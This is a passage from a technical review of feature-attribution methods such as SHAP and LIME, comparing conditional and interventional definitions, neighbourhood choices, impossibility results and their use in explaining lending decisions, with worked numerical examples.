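| x1² | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

Interventional averages differ between the two models because they include the outputs at (2, 0), an input that never occurs, where the first model returns 0 and the second returns 4. Conditional averages are the same for both models because they treat x1 and x2 as carrying the same information, so x2 gets half the credit even in a model that ignores it.

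Aas and colleagues argue that v(S) should be a conditional average, because under squared error that is the best guess at the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Features in real data are rarely independent, so KernelSHAP's answers "might be very wrong". They kept its regression but replaced its independent draws with samples from an estimated conditional distribution. On simulated data with ten dependent, skewed features, the mean absolute error was 1.182 for KernelSHAP, 1.181 for the original TreeSHAP, and 0.199 for their best method. In a simpler test with three features and a linear model, the new methods were more accurate than KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

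*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues the opposite. It distinguishes a feature in the world from the number a user enters into the model. An applicant's loan amount and monthly repayment normally move together, but someone can enter a different loan amount and leave the repayment unchanged. The entered numbers cause the output, so one can find the effect of setting some of them by averaging the output over the usual distribution of the rest, without conditioning on the values that were set. This requires no theory about how the features influence each other in the world. On this view, KernelSHAP computes the right quantity, and the definition it was meant to approximate is wrong.

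Their experiments used linear models, including some trained on smartphone movement data. Interventional attributions came closer than conditional ones to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what interventional averages produce for a linear model. Aas and colleagues similarly measured error against conditional Shapley values, so neither experiment can show which definition is better. Aas and colleagues' results do show that their estimators work for people who want conditional values, and that the original TreeSHAP captured almost none of the dependence between features in that test.

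Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional averages can lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Their linear model predicted diabetes progression from three of ten features, but conditional averages gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

Estimation is also difficult. If every patient has a unique value for every feature, the first feature added identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which features can be added then gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Averaging over similar patients avoids the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with the definition of "similar".

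Their claim that conditional values also violate the linearity axiom is less convincing. In their example, y gets 22.5 in the model y² and 0 in the model x, but 13.25 in the model x + y². However, they treat only one feature as a player in each of the first two models, and both features as players in the third. If both features are players in all three models, y gets 11.25 in y² and 2 in x, which add up to 13.25.

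Sundararajan and Najmi also object that the attributions can violate symmetry. For the function x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2), the two features can receive different attributions if their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average has contributed more to an unusual output. That seems right for a method that explains departures from the average.

Kumar and colleagues consider both definitions flawed. Conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the extra ones are redundant. Suppose the worked model gains a feature x3 that is an exact copy of x2. Because knowing either one reveals the other, the attributions change from (2, 3) to about (2.33, 1.33, 1.33). The shares of x2 and x3 sum to about 2.67 instead of the original 3, so grouping them afterwards doesn't restore the earlier answer.

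Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. If x2 causes its copy, x3, then x3 gets nothing, but x2 still gets 2.67 when the three permitted orders are weighted equally. The method also needs causal knowledge that analysts often lack.

Interventional averages avoid the problem of unused copies but depend on the model's behaviour where it has no training data. For example, Kumar and colleagues consider a feature defined as x3 = x1·x2, where holding x1 and x2 fixed while drawing x3 from another row almost always creates an impossible row. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations make the models look fair.

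The better definition depends on what the explanation is for. If a lender wants to know whether its model uses the gender field, conditional averages can mislead, because they can give gender credit for information it shares with other features even when the model doesn't use it. A regulator who suspects that postcode stands in for race may want that shared credit. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) follows reasoning like the regulator's and mostly uses conditional averages, because they track the model's dependence on the information a feature carries.

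Recent software supports both definitions, so a reader who sees only the word "SHAP" can't tell which one produced a number. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) says the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones. *shapr* (2025) warns that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. *Semiparametric Inference* accepts that marginal values have a sound causal interpretation but says they can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional definition the most common and cites Lundberg and Lee for it, although their formal definition is conditional.

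The choice of method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, then combined the attributions into twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method and lowered it most under KernelSHAP. For two features that were almost independent of the rest, the methods largely agreed.

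### A test on correlated data at the Bank of England

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how correlation between features affects the results practitioners see. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and correlated in the other, with a median absolute pairwise correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data.

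One simulation study trained four kinds of model, from linear regression to a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. Over 500 simulations, it compared these rankings with the ranking of the coefficients that generated the data. Agreement was close to 1 when features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. Features among the three strongest true drivers sometimes ranked outside the top ten.

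Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods are reliable only when features are independent. Their experiment doesn't isolate the methods well, because it judges explanations against the process that generated the data instead of the fitted model. If two features are correlated, a model can rely on one in place of the other and still predict accurately, and a faithful explanation should then reproduce the model's ranking. Correlation also doesn't change interventional SHAP's formula for a linear model, so any loss of agreement there would have to come from the fitted coefficients, the spread of the features or estimation error.

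The test is still relevant to people who use SHAP to learn about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. In its simulations, the explanations agreed poorly with the true effects even when the features were independent and the true relationship was linear. One reason is that SHAP gives zero to a feature at its mean, however large its coefficient. This is compatible with the Bank's near-perfect agreement on independent data if the Bank's rankings average over many rows, because such zeros then matter less.

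Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. For a linear model, this recovers the feature's coefficient when the SHAP values are interventional. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting attributions for groups of related features, because conditional SHAP requires estimating the features' joint distribution and is hard to scale. Grouping makes the division of credit within a group matter less, but the group's total can still depend on which features the analyst includes, as the copied-feature example shows.

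## What goes wrong when the model is not linear near the input?

An attribution can differ from the model's slope at the input, even when the model is smooth and therefore nearly linear at close range. In the worked model x1·x2, each feature's slope is the other feature's value. At (2, 3), the slopes are 3 for x1 and 2 for x2, while SHAP gives 2 to x1 and 3 to x2. Both calculations are correct, but they give opposite rankings.

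Part of the difference comes from units. A slope measures output per unit of the feature, and x2 is two units from its reference value while x1 is only one. Multiplying each slope by that distance gives 3 for x1 and 4 for x2, which puts x2 first again. The rest of the difference comes from the interaction between the features. Both products include it in full, whereas SHAP splits it between x1 and x2. The tangent plane, 6 + 3(x1 − 2) + 2(x2 − 3), predicts −1 at the reference point (1, 1), where the model returns 1. Its error at any point is (x1 − 2)(x2 − 3), which is tiny near the input and zero if only one feature changes.

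### Curves, interactions and steps

Curvature in a single feature distorts slope-based attributions more than it distorts those from LIME or SHAP. For f(x) = x² at x = 3 with a reference of 1, LIME and SHAP both return the full rise of 8, while the slope times the distance is 12. But methods that only switch a feature on and off cannot detect a wave that is zero at both settings, as Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) point out in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* For sin(πx) at x = 3 with a reference of 0, removing the feature doesn't change the output, so its attribution is zero, although the slope there is about −3.14.

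When two features interact, the slope measured for one is no longer accurate once the other changes. In the worked model, x1's slope becomes negative when x2 does.

Tree models are flat between jumps, so their slopes are zero at almost every input. LIME and SHAP remain usable on trees because removing a feature can move the input across a jump. But LIME groups a feature's values into bins, and one bin can contain values from both sides of a jump. Suppose a lender's tree returns 1 for a credit score above 60 and 0 otherwise, and the training scores run evenly from 0 to 100. An applicant with a score of 55 falls in the bin from 50 to 75. Roughly 65% of the altered scores in that bin are above 60, compared with a third of those in the other three bins. LIME's coefficient is the difference, about 0.3, so a failing score appears to count in the applicant's favour.

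In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel study a model that switches between two linear formulas. A bank, for example, might score applicants on x1 and x2 if x6 is at or below zero, and on x3 and x4 otherwise. For an applicant in the first group, changing x3 alone has no effect on the score. Yet if the features are independent and each group holds half the applicants, x3's Shapley value is a quarter of its coefficient times its distance from its mean. The Shapley value averages x3's contribution over every order in which the features can be added, and in half of those orders x3 is added before x6, when there is still a 50% chance that the bank will use x3.

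Amoukou and Brunel count this credit as an error. That seems too strong for SHAP, which explains how the applicant's score differs from the average over everyone, including people whom the bank does score on x3. The credit disappears if the background data come only from the applicant's own group.

LIME's default settings barely separate the two groups. With six features and quartile bins, an altered row keeps 86% of its weight when x6 changes bin, so only about 52% of the total weight falls on the applicant's side of the switch. If x1 and x3 have equal coefficients and sit in matching bins, their LIME attributions are in the ratio 52 to 48, even though the bank uses only x1 for this applicant.

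### A neighbourhood that straddles a decision boundary

A classifier that returns only a label is an extreme case of a step. Suppose a lender approves an application when x1·x2 is at least a threshold t. The input (2, 3) has a product of 6, so it is approved for every t below 6, and the slopes of the classifier's output at that input are zero.

| t | Approved when | Effect of removing each feature alone | SHAP |
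|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | either feature is present | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2.5 | x2 is present | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | both are present | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

SHAP gives the same attributions when either feature would be enough as when the applicant needs both, and so does LIME with a very wide kernel. As the kernel narrows, LIME's coefficients approach the effects of removing each feature on its own. These effects differ between the two cases, but they add up to 0 when either feature is enough and 2 when both are needed, although the output changes by 1 in each case.

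The predicted probability changes more gradually at the decision boundary than the label does, so it helps to explain the probability instead. This helps less with a confident classifier, whose probability stays near 0 or 1 on either side of the boundary and changes sharply across it.

### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han and colleagues show that eight attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, solve the same kind of problem. Each chooses a linear function g to minimise the average of

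ℓ(f, g, x0, ξ)

over random noise ξ that alters the input x0. The distribution of the noise defines the neighbourhood, and the loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. Some methods compare outputs by squared error, while others compare slopes. The constant slope that best matches many different slopes is their average, and SmoothGrad computes exactly that over noisy copies of the input. If the noise shrinks to nothing, only the ordinary slope remains.

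Han and colleagues use zero as the reference. The last column below shows the methods applied to the worked model with its usual reference of (1, 1).

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match | Result at (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | vanishingly small noise | slopes | (3, 2) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes | (3, 2) |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs | (3, 2) |
| Gradient × Input | the input's end of the line to the reference | slopes | (3, 4) |
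| Integrated Gradients | the whole line | slopes | (2, 3) |
| Occlusion | one feature removed at a time | outputs | (3, 4) |
| LIME, σ = 1 | presence vectors, weighted by distance | outputs | (2.46, 3.46) |
| KernelSHAP | presence vectors, Shapley weights | outputs | (2, 3) |

The shared framework explains why the methods disagree even though none of them contains a mistake, but it fits LIME and SHAP a little loosely. LIME approximates a model of continuous inputs with a function of ones and zeros, which Han and colleagues concede is not true function approximation. KernelSHAP uses regression only to compute Shapley values.

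Their no-free-lunch theorem uses a distance d between the model and the class of simple functions. Each simple function has a largest loss over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest losses. They prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest loss is at least d. This follows from the definition of d, since every simple function has a loss of at least d at some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input has the required loss.

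Every linear surrogate for the worked model is off by at least 0.5 on at least one of the four presence vectors. LIME's equal-weight fit has a largest error of 0.5, the smallest possible for a linear surrogate.

The theorem rules nothing out when d is zero, which happens when the model is linear and one surrogate can fit it everywhere. It also concerns the largest loss, not the average, and that loss may occur in a neighbourhood of inputs that nobody cares about. Some methods can therefore still be better than others for a given purpose, but "best explanation" has no clear meaning until someone specifies the neighbourhood and the loss.

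Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among methods. If the model is linear, some noise setting should make the method return the model's own coefficients. On continuous features, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients and C-LIME pass. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input instead return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the three that pass for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion for binary ones.

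This advice favors slopes. But someone who wants to know how much a feature contributed, as in the example of the two investments, needs the coefficient times the value. The check also covers only models that a linear surrogate can reproduce. On a decision tree with continuous features, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad pass the check in principle but return zero in practice, because they average slopes that are almost all zero.

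### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

A wide neighbourhood includes regions far from the input where the model bends or jumps, and the linear fit averages over them. But a narrow neighbourhood can leave the regression with almost no data. With ten features and four bins each, a random altered row matches the original in every feature about once in a million draws, and in exactly nine about once in 35,000. LIME draws 5,000 rows by default, so under a very narrow kernel the coefficients either shrink towards zero or depend on which close rows happened to be drawn.

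Garreau and von Luxburg found no principled rule for choosing the width, and the best choice can differ between inputs to the same model. When Gaudel and colleagues explained a deep network's predictions for three time series, the best-fitting widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a logistic regression, the same width was best for all three.

A moderate change in LIME's kernel width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 rows and 20 features, and ran LIME with a width equal to the median distance between rows. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. Some of those were probably close to zero, where a change of sign means little, but a user who sees results at only one width cannot know which signs would change at another.

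LIME's answer can also change between runs at a fixed width, because it samples the altered inputs at random. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of six predictions from a random forest. Their synthetic data had eight features. A decision tree used the first three to split the inputs into six regions, and within each region three features determined the label.

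LIME selected different features from run to run. It also favoured the features that defined the splits, and in three of the regions these masked the features that determined the label there. When the researchers sampled from a distribution ten times narrower for an input in one of those regions, LIME identified the correct local features.

Drawing more samples reduces the variation between runs, and four times as many samples roughly halve the random error. More samples do not remove LIME's tendency to select the splitting features, which comes from the size of the neighbourhood, and with enough samples LIME would select them every time.

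On a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, 50 runs consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. Zhang, Song and colleagues call these explanations trustworthy, partly for that reason. The consistency shows that sampling error was small, but not that the neighbourhood was suitable.

### Does LIME fit some groups worse than others?

If LIME's errors depend on the model's shape near the input, they may be more common for some groups of people than for others. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared two groups by how often LIME's surrogate gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the model. They simulated 20,000 people and trained logistic regressions and neural networks on the data.

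| Change to the simulated data | Largest gap between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fewer people from one group in training | 1.6 |
| A relevant variable left out | 1.6 |
| Part of one group's range missing from training | 4.5 |
| A feature predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |

The gap of 27.6 points arose with a neural network that did not have the group variable. It fell to 5.9 points when the network had that variable, and it was below 1 point for logistic regressions. A linear surrogate easily approximates a linear model, so the logistic regressions had a small gap without being better models of the data. In this simulation, the other variables nearly reveal a person's group, so the network could have learned to switch between two rules, which would cause the same problem for LIME as the bank's two formulas.

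In the Adult dataset, which records the income and background of 48,842 people, the agreement between surrogate and model differed between men and women by 4.6 to 7.8 points, depending on the model and whether it used gender. Leaving gender out narrowed the gap here, but widened it for neural networks in the simulation of differing relationships. The simulated causes therefore don't apply directly to real data.

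Agreement on a label is also a lenient standard, since a surrogate can match the model's label even when its coefficients are wrong. The study tested only LIME, so it doesn't show whether SHAP has similar gaps.

### What the remedies gain and cost

S-LIME, which samples continuously around the input, avoids the collapse at narrow widths. It raised the average R² from 0.31 to 0.79 for a neural network on the COMPAS data, and R² rose from 0.10 to 0.73 for a deep network on one set of time series. For a random forest on COMPAS, both methods scored 0.30. These figures use the best width for each method, and each method seems to have been scored on its own neighbourhood, so some of the improvement may come from a neighbourhood that is easier to fit. At narrow widths, S-LIME also no longer measures the effect of removing a feature, because its slopes describe small changes.

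A quadratic surrogate can represent interactions between pairs of features directly. In the worked model, the surrogate 1 + z1 + 2·z2 + 2·z1·z2 reproduces all four outputs. The product is the only useful quadratic term, because squaring a one or a zero leaves it unchanged. Adding products makes the explanation longer, since ten features have 45 pairs and thirty have 435, and the regression needs more samples to estimate all the coefficients. The surrogate still can't fully represent interactions among more than two features, as when a detector responds only if five superpixels are all present. Gaudel and colleagues mention one quadratic version, QLIME-A, and consider its interpretability debatable.

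An interaction index measures the joint effect of two features without fitting a quadratic surface. For a model with only two features, it is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. If those outputs are 6, 2, 3 and 1, the index is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, and those 2 points arise only when both features are present. With more features, the joint effect depends on which others are present, so we must choose how to average over them. The index also depends on the reference values used for absent features.

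Tree surrogates can follow jumps in the model's output that a linear surrogate smooths away. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares linear surrogates with ordinary and neural decision trees. The linear surrogates gave similar explanations across large neighbourhoods, but they fitted the model poorly, and the paper attributes the similarity to their rigidity. Explanations from ordinary trees changed abruptly when an input crossed a split. Neural trees gave nearby inputs similar explanations, but mainly in small neighbourhoods. More flexible surrogates still need good sampling, which accounted for most of the improvement that Shrestha and colleagues measured.

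*ABLE* (2025) focuses on the decision boundary. It fits its local model to adversarial pairs, which it builds by making small changes that flip the classifier's label. This suits a person who wants to know what separates approval from refusal. But the method still requires a choice of width, in the form of a neighbourhood radius, for which the paper tests five values between 0.2 and 1.0.

Amoukou and Brunel explain groups of inputs instead of each input separately. Their method, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which the same features matter, then measures how much the prediction error grows within each group when a feature is left out. If a group lies entirely on one side of the bank's switch, the formula on the other side cannot affect the result for features that play no part in the switch. If a group mixes the two sides, the other formula can affect the result again, in proportion to the mixture.

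R-LOCO's scores also lack a sign, so an applicant can't learn from them whether debt helped or hurt. The missing sign can also make the grouping fail. If a model returns x2 when x1 is positive and −x2 when x1 is negative, the two regimes produce identical scores, so R-LOCO can't separate them unless it records signs.

Koriche and colleagues encode each feature as +1 or −1 and look for a linear function with at most k non-zero weights that exactly matches the model's prediction at the input. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME does not guarantee such a match, even for linear models.

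The guarantee relates two errors. Fidelity error is the average squared difference between surrogate and model over the neighbourhood, divided by four. Relevance error applies the same measure to the difference between the model's output and its original prediction, but only over altered inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the original. Koriche and colleagues prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

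where a larger σ means a tighter neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's σ. The factor has a simple origin. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so all k features in the explanation do so with that probability raised to the power k. Whenever they do, the surrogate's score stays the same. Restricting an average to a set of cases can raise it by at most one divided by the probability of that set. With k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0 but only about 1.9 at σ = 2.

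The bound limits the effect of a poor fit but does not prevent one. Strong interactions near the input make the fidelity error large, which weakens the guarantee. In the experiments, LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error because it did not have to match the prediction at the input, but it always did worse on relevance.

Computation is another problem. An exact solver certified the best solution within seconds on small and medium problems but not on the largest. A faster approximate algorithm handled all of them, but the number of samples required for its guarantee grows rapidly as the neighbourhood shrinks.

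The formula also has no constant term, so reversing every feature reverses the sign of the prediction. In the paper's loan example, a low debt ratio takes 3 points off the interest rate and a short credit history adds 11, which gives a rate of 8%. For an applicant with a high debt ratio and a long credit history, the same formula predicts −8%.

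## Can an attribution tell how the model would respond to a change?

A SHAP value is a feature's share of the gap between one score and the typical score, and it does not measure how the score would change if the feature changed. If a bank refuses a loan and lists −0.30 next to the applicant's debt, the applicant will probably conclude that paying off debt would raise the score, but the score might rise a lot, a little or not at all.

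US law encourages the applicant's reading. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, partly so that applicants can find a way to get a different one, which researchers call recourse. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that lenders commonly give the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as the reasons.

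Developers read attributions the same way when they look for spurious features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a watermark on an X-ray. If the watermark scores near zero, a developer may conclude that the model would return the same diagnosis without it.

A feature that is present in the input can score zero and still matter a great deal. This is easy to miss, even for critics of these methods. Cheon and colleagues write that a feature with a score of zero "can be changed arbitrarily without changing the prediction", and they cite the missingness property, but that property concerns features that are already absent from the input.

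### A test based only on the attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. For a fixed input, feature and set of background data, the reader tries to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. The reader sees the attributions but not the model, and may use some randomness in choosing an answer.

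Two numbers describe how good the test is. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that it answers yes among all the models for which yes is correct. Specificity is the lowest probability that it answers no among all the models for which no is correct. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Flipping a biased coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time, instead of using the attributions, gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

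The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. However cleverly the test uses the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves equality, so no test can beat guessing by this measure. This theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions, unlike Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, which limits how well a simple function can fit the model.

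The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the question concerns the model's behaviour only in some region around the input, while part of the background data lies outside that region. The second is that the model could behave quite differently outside the region than inside it. Piecewise linear functions and neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

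### Why the attribution can stay the same while the response reverses

SHAP gives f(x) = x² an attribution of zero at x = 1/√3 (about 0.577) when background values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, although the slope there is about 1.15. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average output over the background, and both are 1/3. The function −x² also has an attribution of zero at this point, with a slope of about −1.15, and so does a constant function, with a slope of zero. A reader who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell which of the three functions produced it.

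The general proof constructs such pairs. It starts with one model for which the correct answer is yes and another for which it is no. It then changes the second model only far from the input, which preserves the correct answers, until that model's background average gives it the same attribution as the first. Because the attributions match, the test returns yes with the same probability, q, for both models. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so they add up to at most 1.

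With several features, the proof can use models that sum one function per feature. Linearity and completeness then require each feature's attribution to equal its function's value at the input minus that function's background average.

The same thing can happen to the worked model. At (2, 3), with reference values of (1, 1), x1·x2 has SHAP values of 2 and 3. So does this model:

1 + 5(x1 − 1) − 3(x1 − 1)² + 1.5(x2 − 1)

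Both models return 6 at the input and 1 at the reference. But increasing x1 from 2 to 3 raises the first model's output to 9 and lowers the second's to 2.

### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

Sensitivity and specificity, as defined here, are worst cases over a large class of models, so attributions may do better on a bank's model. But even on a simple model, they can do badly on average. For x², with inputs and background values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the SHAP value is x² − 1/3, which has the opposite sign to the slope for half of the inputs.

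The sign of a SHAP value doesn't reliably show the direction of the response, even for a linear model. A feature with a positive slope gets a negative score when its value is below average. Dividing the score by the feature's value minus its mean, as Ragodos and colleagues suggest, gives the correct sign for linear models. For x² with the same background, however, the quotient has the wrong sign whenever x is between −0.577 and 0.577, which is 58% of the range.

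Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using two tasks. The recourse task was to determine which way to change a feature, and the spurious-feature task was to determine whether the network was sensitive to a feature at all. LIME and plain gradients could do better than SHAP on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

These results matter more in practice than the theorem because nobody designed the networks to defeat the attributions. However, the tabular results do not rule out that some methods are useful on some models.

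### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME's attributions are not complete, but that does not show that they predict how the model would respond to a change. For the function x², LIME's default version for tabular data, which divides each feature into four bins, gives an attribution of about 0.33 at both x = 0.577 and x = −0.577, although the slope is 1.15 at the first point and −1.15 at the second.

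Gradients give the slope, so they correctly predict the model's response to very small changes. But applicants rarely ask about changes that small, and a decision tree's gradient is almost always zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave the case of conditional SHAP open. Conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem in general, because its values equal the interventional ones when features are independent or when there is only one feature. The x² example therefore applies to both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different negative result, about rankings of correlated features. If two such features have equal effects, then for any model in which conditional SHAP ranks one above the other, there is an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking.

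Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method, even one designed for recourse, can always point towards a change that works and also be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the attributions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose value on some feature lies between −1 and 1, and nobody can change that value by more than 1.2. An applicant at 0.5 can succeed only by raising it, and an applicant at −0.5 only by lowering it, so the attribution has to switch sign between them. If it changes smoothly, it passes through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no direction even though a change that works exists. One remedy Fokkema et al. propose is to return several attributions instead of one.

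### Zero for the feature that decides the outcome

Huang and Marques-Silva reached a similar conclusion from logic. Their critique, first set out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compares Shapley values with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation for the input, and irrelevant otherwise.

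*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are two features, each 0 or 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant. Fixing x2 guarantees nothing, so x2 is irrelevant.

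The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if only x1 is known, 1.25 if only x2 is known, and 1 if both are known. Adding x1 contributes 0.25 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Adding x2 contributes 0.5 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. A reader who used these scores to decide which feature to change would choose x2, which has no effect at this input, instead of x1, the only feature that can change the output by itself.

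Létoffé and colleagues build a continuous function of two real-valued features with the same defect, so the defect doesn't depend on jumps in the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) measured how common the problem is in two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. In 19.7% of inputs to the first tree and about 17% to the second, at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. For five other classifiers, the figure ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The tree percentages count every possible combination of feature values once, including combinations that few or no patients have, so they are not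 estimates of how often a doctor would meet the problem.

One of the meningitis cases also shows that the critique leaves out evidence against a prediction when other evidence outweighs it. The tree gave a positive diagnosis to a patient without petechiae (small spots on the skin). The patient's age and the absence of vomiting together guaranteed the diagnosis, as did age and zone together. Petechiae were therefore irrelevant as Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance, yet their absence scored −0.143, about three times the size of the scores for vomiting and zone. The score reflects that the tree gives a positive diagnosis less often on average without petechiae. Their absence counted against the diagnosis, but other features outweighed it.

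### Repaired scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the failures entirely to the value function. Its repair keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the average output with a value that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example above, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The repaired scores are never negative, so they give no direction for a change. Like SHAP, they can also fail to distinguish a decision that needs both features from one where either is enough. For example, if a lender approves applications for which x1·x2 reaches a threshold, and each feature can take only its present or reference value, the repaired scores are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

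Checking whether some features guarantee a complex model's prediction is hard, so a tool called nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs. It accepts a set of features if every sampled row that matches the input on those features has the same prediction. A set can therefore pass without guaranteeing the prediction. For example, if no other sampled row has the applicant's exact income, income alone counts as sufficient.

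Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the list. When they ranked features by signed SHAP scores, the average overlap was 0 on images of handwritten digits and at most 0.17 on the three datasets with boosted trees. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, but the averages for two decision trees were 0.84 and 0.70. Low overlap shows that the tools measure different things, but it doesn't show which one is more useful.

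### Is SHAP answering a different question?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain why a prediction differs from the average, not to predict how the model would respond to a change. For x² at 0.577, the prediction equals the average, so zero is the right answer.

Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They cannot see how any interpretation of the scores could avoid misleading people when the feature that decides the outcome gets zero and a feature that plays no part gets the largest score. They also quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko said that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. But x2 in the table above does influence the model whenever x1 is 0, so that claim fails only if "influence" refers to this one input rather than the whole model.

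The defenders are right about what SHAP computes, and the petechiae score shows that the result can be informative. But their reply does not defend how lenders use SHAP. An applicant who receives a list of principal reasons cannot tell that the list explains a difference from the average.

A better defence is that people usually look at more than one attribution. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post otherwise sceptical of the field, notes that SHAP provably does the right thing for models that add up one function per feature. The theorem's counterexamples include such models, but the theorem is about the attribution of a single input. Plotting the SHAP values for x² at many inputs gives the curve x² − 1/3, which has the correct slope everywhere.

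When features interact, a plot of SHAP values against a feature can have the wrong slope. In the worked model, x1's SHAP value is (x1 − 1)(x2 + 1)/2. Plotted against x1 with x2 held at 3, it has a slope of 2, while the model's slope is 3. With x2 held at −0.5, the plotted slope is 0.25 and the model's is −0.5, so even the direction is wrong. The plot also requires many runs of the model on altered inputs, and anyone who can run the model that often can instead make the change in question and look at the output.

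### Querying the model directly

Running the model at (3, 3) shows what happens to x1·x2 when x1 rises from 2 to 3 while x2 stays at 3. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model in this way for any well-defined question, and they derive how many runs it takes to reach a chosen sensitivity and specificity. The number of runs needed rises with the number of features that may change together, and someone first has to specify which changes count.

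Cheon and colleagues turn the idea into a score for lending called responsiveness, which is the share of feasible changes to a feature that would lead to approval. Suppose a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one. The number of loans scores 2/3. If adding a guarantor always leads to approval, that feature scores 1, and age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

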